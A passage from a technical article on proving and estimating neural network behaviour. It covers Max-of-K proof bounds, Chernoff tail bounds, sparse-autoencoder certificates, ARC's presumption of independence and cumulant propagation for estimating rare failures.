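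The proof is also incomplete. The researchers have not worked out how to handle layer normalisation, though they suggest training networks without it. For attention, they can decompose the scores but have no complete argument. They first subtract the average activations at each position and train the crosscoder on the remainder. Each score then splits exactly into four parts, because the query and the key are each the sum of an average and a text-specific part. The part of the score that combines the two text-specific parts is a sum over pairs of features, and a proof could compute each pair's coefficient in advance. In the example they plot, one pair has a much larger coefficient than any other, so a short list of pairs might be enough. They have not yet dealt with the OV circuit.

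They suggest splitting up the interaction error in other ways and grouping similar input tokens so that each group gets its own bound. They expect such improvements to lengthen the proof.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) obtained informative certificates for much larger models by measuring the error instead of bounding its worst case. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, they replaced the activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, ran the remaining layers as usual, and recorded how much the loss changed on held-out text. After allowing for sampling error, they obtained upper bounds on the average loss of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B that are lower than the loss from assigning every token equal probability.

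Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's method needs no Lipschitz constants, because the measured change already includes the later layers' effect on the error. In Llama-3-8B, they found later layers easier to certify, partly because fewer layers remained to amplify the error. But the bounds hold only with a chosen probability over the sampled texts, and they don't cover the worst input. The method also doesn't save computation, since it runs the full model on every sample. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that measuring the model's loss directly gives a tighter bound. They use the autoencoder to test whether its features preserve enough of what the model does.

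## Probabilistic bounds and heuristic estimates instead of the worst case

A worst-case bound on noise fails if a single bad input exists, however rare. A proof can instead bound the share of inputs on which the noise is large enough to change the answer. Or researchers can give up certainty and estimate the noise, treating its parts as independent unless they know a reason they aren't.

### Bounding the share of failing inputs

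A Max-of-K model can give the wrong answer when the input contains many 62s and a single 63. At the average attention slope, 63 gets 3.44 times as much attention as one copy of 62, so four copies of 62 outweigh it and the model outputs 62. Training does little to correct this error because such inputs almost never occur in random training data. A proof about accuracy can also allow for the error, as long as it shows that these inputs are rare.

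Fix the maximum, the query token and one wrong answer. As in the cubic proof, let *w*_t be the exponential of token *t*'s attention score, and let *v*_t be the amount by which copying *t* favours the wrong answer over the right one. Let *u* be the direct path's contribution plus an allowance for the small effects of position. The wrong answer wins or ties only if Σ *w*_t *v*_t / Σ *w*_t + *u* is at least zero. Multiplying by Σ *w*_t, which is always positive, turns this into

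*S* = Σ *f*(*t*) ≥ 0, where *f*(*t*) = *w*_t (*v*_t + *u*).

The softmax denominator is gone, and each token now adds a fixed amount to *S* whatever the other tokens are. Counting exactly how many sequences push such a sum past zero is hard in general, but a Chernoff bound limits the number. For any positive *λ*, the quantity e^(*λS*) is at least 1 whenever *S* ≥ 0, and it is never negative. The probability that *S* ≥ 0 is therefore at most the average of e^(*λS*). If the tokens are independent, that average is a product with one factor per position:

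P(*S* ≥ 0) ≤ E[e^(*λS*)] = Π E[e^(*λf*(*t*))].

Each factor is an average over at most 64 tokens. No formula gives the best *λ*, but every positive *λ* gives a valid bound, so gradient descent can search for a good one beforehand. As with the table of gaps, that search does not count toward the proof's length.

The model fails if any of the 63 wrong answers scores higher than the right one, so the proof adds up their 63 bounds. This step, the union bound, overcounts only the sequences on which several wrong answers score higher. Such sequences should be uncommon, because usually at most one wrong answer comes close to the right one's score.

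In an idealised example, a 20-token sequence contains one 63 and 19 random tokens between 0 and 62, and the model has the average slope and copying strength of the four-token models. Without noise, it wrongly answers 62 only if at least four of the 19 tokens are 62s, which happens in 0.02 percent of these sequences. The Chernoff bound gives 0.4 percent, which is 20 times too high but still certifies 99.6 percent of the sequences. Including the other wrong answers through the union bound adds almost nothing, since the model would need twelve copies of 61 to answer 61. The cubic proof would certify only about 56 percent. Because 18 copies of either 61 or 62 would outweigh the 63, it has to reject both as third tokens, and so discards every sequence that contains one of them.

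If noise can favour any wrong answer by up to 5 logits, three copies of 62 are enough for a failure. The true share of failures rises to about 0.3 percent and the Chernoff bound to about 9 percent, so the proof still certifies about 91 percent of inputs. The proof assumes the worst-case noise of 5 logits on every input, so the gain comes entirely from counting how rarely the tokens combine to cause a failure.

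Nobody seems to have published a certified accuracy obtained this way for a trained model. The room for improvement is smaller than the example suggests, because models trained on 20 tokens appear to have sharper attention. The cubic proof already certifies 88.4 percent accuracy for these models, whose true accuracy is 99.5 percent.

### Where the independence comes from

The product formula requires independent tokens. Tokens in a uniformly random sequence are independent, but fixing the maximum at 50, for example, makes them dependent, because at least one position must then hold a 50. The proof can restore independence by treating each choice of positions for the maximum as a separate case. The remaining tokens are then independent and uniform over the smaller numbers. This case split doesn't make the words in text independent, because neighbouring words predict each other, so a proof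 would first need to bound how strongly they do.

For short inputs, enumerating every sequence takes less computation than the proof. Ignoring position effects, the proof computes about 5.5 million exponentials for each possible number of copies of the maximum. For four-token inputs, the total is 22 million, more than the 16.8 million possible sequences. For twenty-token inputs, it is 110 million, compared with about 10³⁶ sequences.

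The same inequality gives the tail bound missing from the superposition example, which has 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. Suppose each feature is on independently with probability 1 in 1,000, so that ten are on at a time on average. By a rough calculation from a typical row of inner products, interference makes a given feature that is off read as on in at most one input in 11,000. This bound holds for one particular set of directions, which a theorem about random directions could not guarantee. But a union bound over all 10,000 readouts only limits the probability of any error to about 0.9, so the proof guarantees that all of them are right at once with a probability of only about 0.1. If overlapping features tend to occur together, even the bound for one readout no longer applies.

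### The presumption of independence

The inputs in the Chernoff proof are independent. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, instead use independence as a default guess. If we have estimates of the probabilities of two events and know nothing about how the events are related, we multiply the estimates to get the probability that both occur, and revise the result if we later notice a connection.

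Their example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near 10,000 is prime with probability about 1/ln 10,000, or 1 in 9.2. If *x* being prime were independent of *x* + 2 being prime, both would be prime about once in 85 tries, which predicts 1.2 pairs between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, but a count that small can easily differ from its expected value by chance.

The same reasoning leads to a more serious error when applied to *x* and *x* + 1. The estimate is unchanged, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair of primes, because one of the two numbers is always even. The original estimate's probabilities allow for chance variation but not for an overlooked connection like this one. Accounting for parity also improves the estimate for twin primes. If *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by larger primes partly offsets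 this, and all the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30 percent.

Christiano and colleagues would like to turn such reasoning into an algorithm, called a heuristic estimator. It would take any set of arguments and always return a best guess, whereas a proof checker can't establish anything until it receives a valid proof. They list six properties the estimator should have, including that it respects proofs and ignores irrelevant arguments, but they knew of no estimator with all six.

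Proofs, sampling and heuristic estimates differ in what they assume about unchecked inputs. Suppose a network answers yes or no on 1,000 inputs, and we have checked 100 of the answers and found them all correct. A proof has to count the other 900 as failures, so it certifies 10 percent accuracy. Sampling treats the 100 as representative and puts the accuracy near 100 percent. A heuristic estimator with no other information gives each unchecked answer even odds of being correct, which makes 55 percent. That estimate will rise only if someone supplies an argument about how the network works. ARC, the nonprofit that funded the Max-of-K work, calls such estimates "mechanistic". The term has no formal definition yet, but ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains it as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen.

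### Estimating a network's output without running it

ARC has organised its recent research around a conjecture that such estimates can compete with sampling. Eric Neyman calls it the matching sampling principle in *ARC progress update* (2025). Roughly, the conjecture is that every network has a short explanation of its structure that lets a mechanistic estimator predict the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same computation.

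ARC is mainly interested in rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the catastrophe by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows that it requires these three independent conditions can estimate each condition's probability from roughly a million runs and multiply the estimates.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the conjecture for MLPs with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Its method, cumulant propagation, describes the activations at each layer by statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian distribution and measure how far the distribution of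 activations differs from a Gaussian.

The algorithm starts from the cumulants of the input. It uses an exact formula for how a weight matrix changes them, but approximates the effect of an activation function by keeping only cumulants up to some order *K*. In the simplest case, a neuron whose input is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation *σ* has an average ReLU output of *σ*/√(2π), or about 0.4*σ*, which can be calculated without running the network. Discarding the higher cumulants generalises the presumption of independence, since it means assuming that the neurons have no relationships beyond those the algorithm tracks.

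The covariance between two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, but a neuron's covariance with itself does not. Wu and colleagues therefore handle powers of a single neuron's activation separately in the truncation. With this and a related correction, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/*n*^*K* for a network of width *n*, whereas the error stopped shrinking with width when both were left out.

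For a fixed number of layers and high enough accuracy, the best version is faster than sampling by a factor of *n* at the same error. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, and Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks experimentally. At width 256, the faster versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling once *K* reached 4. These comparisons are based on floating-point operations; in actual running time, the algorithms are often slower than sampling because ARC has not optimised the code.

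The advantage is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output neuron's input exceeds 3 and compared their method with sampling 5,695 inputs, which takes similar computation. For probabilities below about 1 in 5,695, sampling does worse than guessing zero. Their method's relative error stayed under 30 percent for probabilities 100 times lower.

None of this certifies a particular network, because the theorem limits only the average error over random choices of weights. An unlucky set of weights can make the estimate wrong by any amount. AIcrowd, a competition platform that ran a contest with ARC to improve the estimators, also states that the current methods break down as depth grows. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the later round used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep.

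Trained networks are harder still. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular high-order relationships important, and that an algorithm that tracks only the lowest orders will miss them. ARC hopes to give the estimator "advice" about which relationships to follow, updated at each step of training. ARC is not close to having this, and *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that ARC lacks "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

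### The attention noise compared with random matrices

The attention noise in Max-of-K is a small test of the presumption on a trained network, because the true answer is known. The noise is the product of four leftover matrices whose entries look random. Gross and colleagues replaced those entries with random numbers of the same spread and computed the row difference of the product. Random matrices give 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13, while the real value is 1.85, about four standard deviations higher.

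The estimate of 1.31 is fairly good. It is 29 percent too low, whereas the worst-case bounds that also avoid multiplying the matrices together were 97 and 2,732. The error makes no practical difference, since the estimate and the true value are both far below the roughly 7 needed to reverse the order of two neighbouring tokens. But a proof can't use the estimate as an upper bound, because it is below the true value.

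The hypothesis that the noise is fully random fails. Four standard deviations is far too large a discrepancy to be chance, and the main model isn't unusual, since the average over all 151 models is 1.99. The models also differ much more than chance allows. Their row differences have a standard deviation of 0.68, although the product of the leftovers' Frobenius norms varies by only about 5 percent from model to model. Some models' noise must have considerably more structure than others'.

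The structure seems to be concentrated in the largest entries. By a rough calculation, random leftovers of this size would give the product a Frobenius norm of about 10.7, compared with the actual norm of about 12. The noise as a whole is therefore only 12 percent stronger than random noise, while its largest gap is 41 percent wider. This fits with the biggest errors occurring where the query and the attended token are both large.

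Gross and colleagues hypothesized that training does little to remove these errors, because a large maximum is usually well above the other tokens. But the maximum is 32 or more in about 94 percent of random four-token sequences, so one could also argue that training should remove errors best for large maxima, where it sees the most examples. The hypothesis is plausible but needs to be tested, for instance by retraining the model on sequences in which all maxima are equally common and exceed the other tokens by equally wide margins.

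If the hypothesis is right, estimating the noise is like estimating the number of twin primes. The presumption of independence gives a first estimate of roughly the right size, which we can then correct using a fact about how the network came about.

### No short reason, or none found yet

Gross and colleagues suspect that when a noise term looks small but a proof can only bound it loosely, there is often no short reason why the errors don't build up. They cite results by Hänni and colleagues on error correction in randomly initialised networks. These networks are untrained, so if their errors stay small, a learned mechanism can't be the reason. The only explanation available is that their weights are typical. A proof about one particular network can't rely on that, because untypical weights might pass every quick check.

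The competing interpretation is that apparent noise is often behaviour nobody has understood yet. Randomising the supposed noise and running the altered network can help to tell the two apart. If the network works as well as before, the details of the noise did not matter, but if it performs worse, the noise contained part of the mechanism. Members of the group reported very preliminary evidence from other toy models, modular addition in particular, that randomising the noise made results deteriorate steeply, in much the same way as the proofs' bounds did. Only a narrow range of cases seemed to involve noise that was truly structureless yet impossible to bound compactly.

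The later algebra studies mostly support this reading. In modular addition, an earlier explanation had left the MLP layer to brute force, but the layer turned out to approximate an integral. In the group-operation networks, the models with vacuous bounds departed from the explanation in ways the researchers could identify. The attention noise in Max-of-K, however, is mostly random, and although it contains some structure, the model seems to work no worse without it. A loose bound alone therefore can't show which case applies, so researchers have to run the replacement separately for each noise term.

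Researchers could also decide in advance what level of variation counts as noise, by adding noise of a known strength to every layer during training and use. Any mechanism the network relies on would have to be strong enough to survive the added noise, so researchers could safely treat unexplained variation below that level as noise.

ARC appears to hold the opposite view from Gross and colleagues. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, bets that all computational phenomena have good explanations. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Neyman allows ARC's explanations to be as large as the network and incomprehensible to humans. ARC also relies on the presumption of independence, under which a heuristic estimate assumes that errors cancel and needs an explanation only when they don't. Truly random noise therefore needs no further explanation in ARC's approach, whereas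 a proof would still require a reason for the cancellation, and there is none to find.

### The case for proofs, and the reply

That default is convenient, but it can severely underestimate risk. In the example of three one-in-a-million conditions, suppose that one unusual kind of input triggers all three. The true probability of catastrophe is then up to one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Someone who wants assurance about rare failures worries about exactly this kind of hidden connection.

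Heuristic arguments are also easier to misuse. Adding a valid argument to a proof never forces the bound to get worse, but Christiano and colleagues concede that a valid argument can move a heuristic estimate away from the truth. Whoever chooses the arguments can therefore steer the result, for example by presenting the density of the primes and leaving out the argument about even numbers. In the AXRP interview, Gross told Filan that resistance to gaming was one reason for wanting proofs. Finding an estimator that resists such selective arguments is still an open problem for ARC.

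A proof has to exclude every possible connection, including those that nobody has any reason to suspect. The heuristic case for infinitely many twin primes takes a few lines, but the conjecture was still unproven when Christiano and colleagues wrote about it. ARC plans to deal with hidden connections by watching the network while it trains and recording structure as it forms, because that structure might be impossible to find efficiently from the finished weights. Christiano thinks there is a less than 50 percent chance that good explanations of trained networks are practical to find, and about a 10 percent chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals in time.

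Gross said in the interview that he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up, although he named randomness as the biggest problem. The Max-of-K paper uses proofs, but in it Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might relax the worst case to "typical-case heuristic guarantees" for noise that compounds, citing Christiano, Neyman and Xu.
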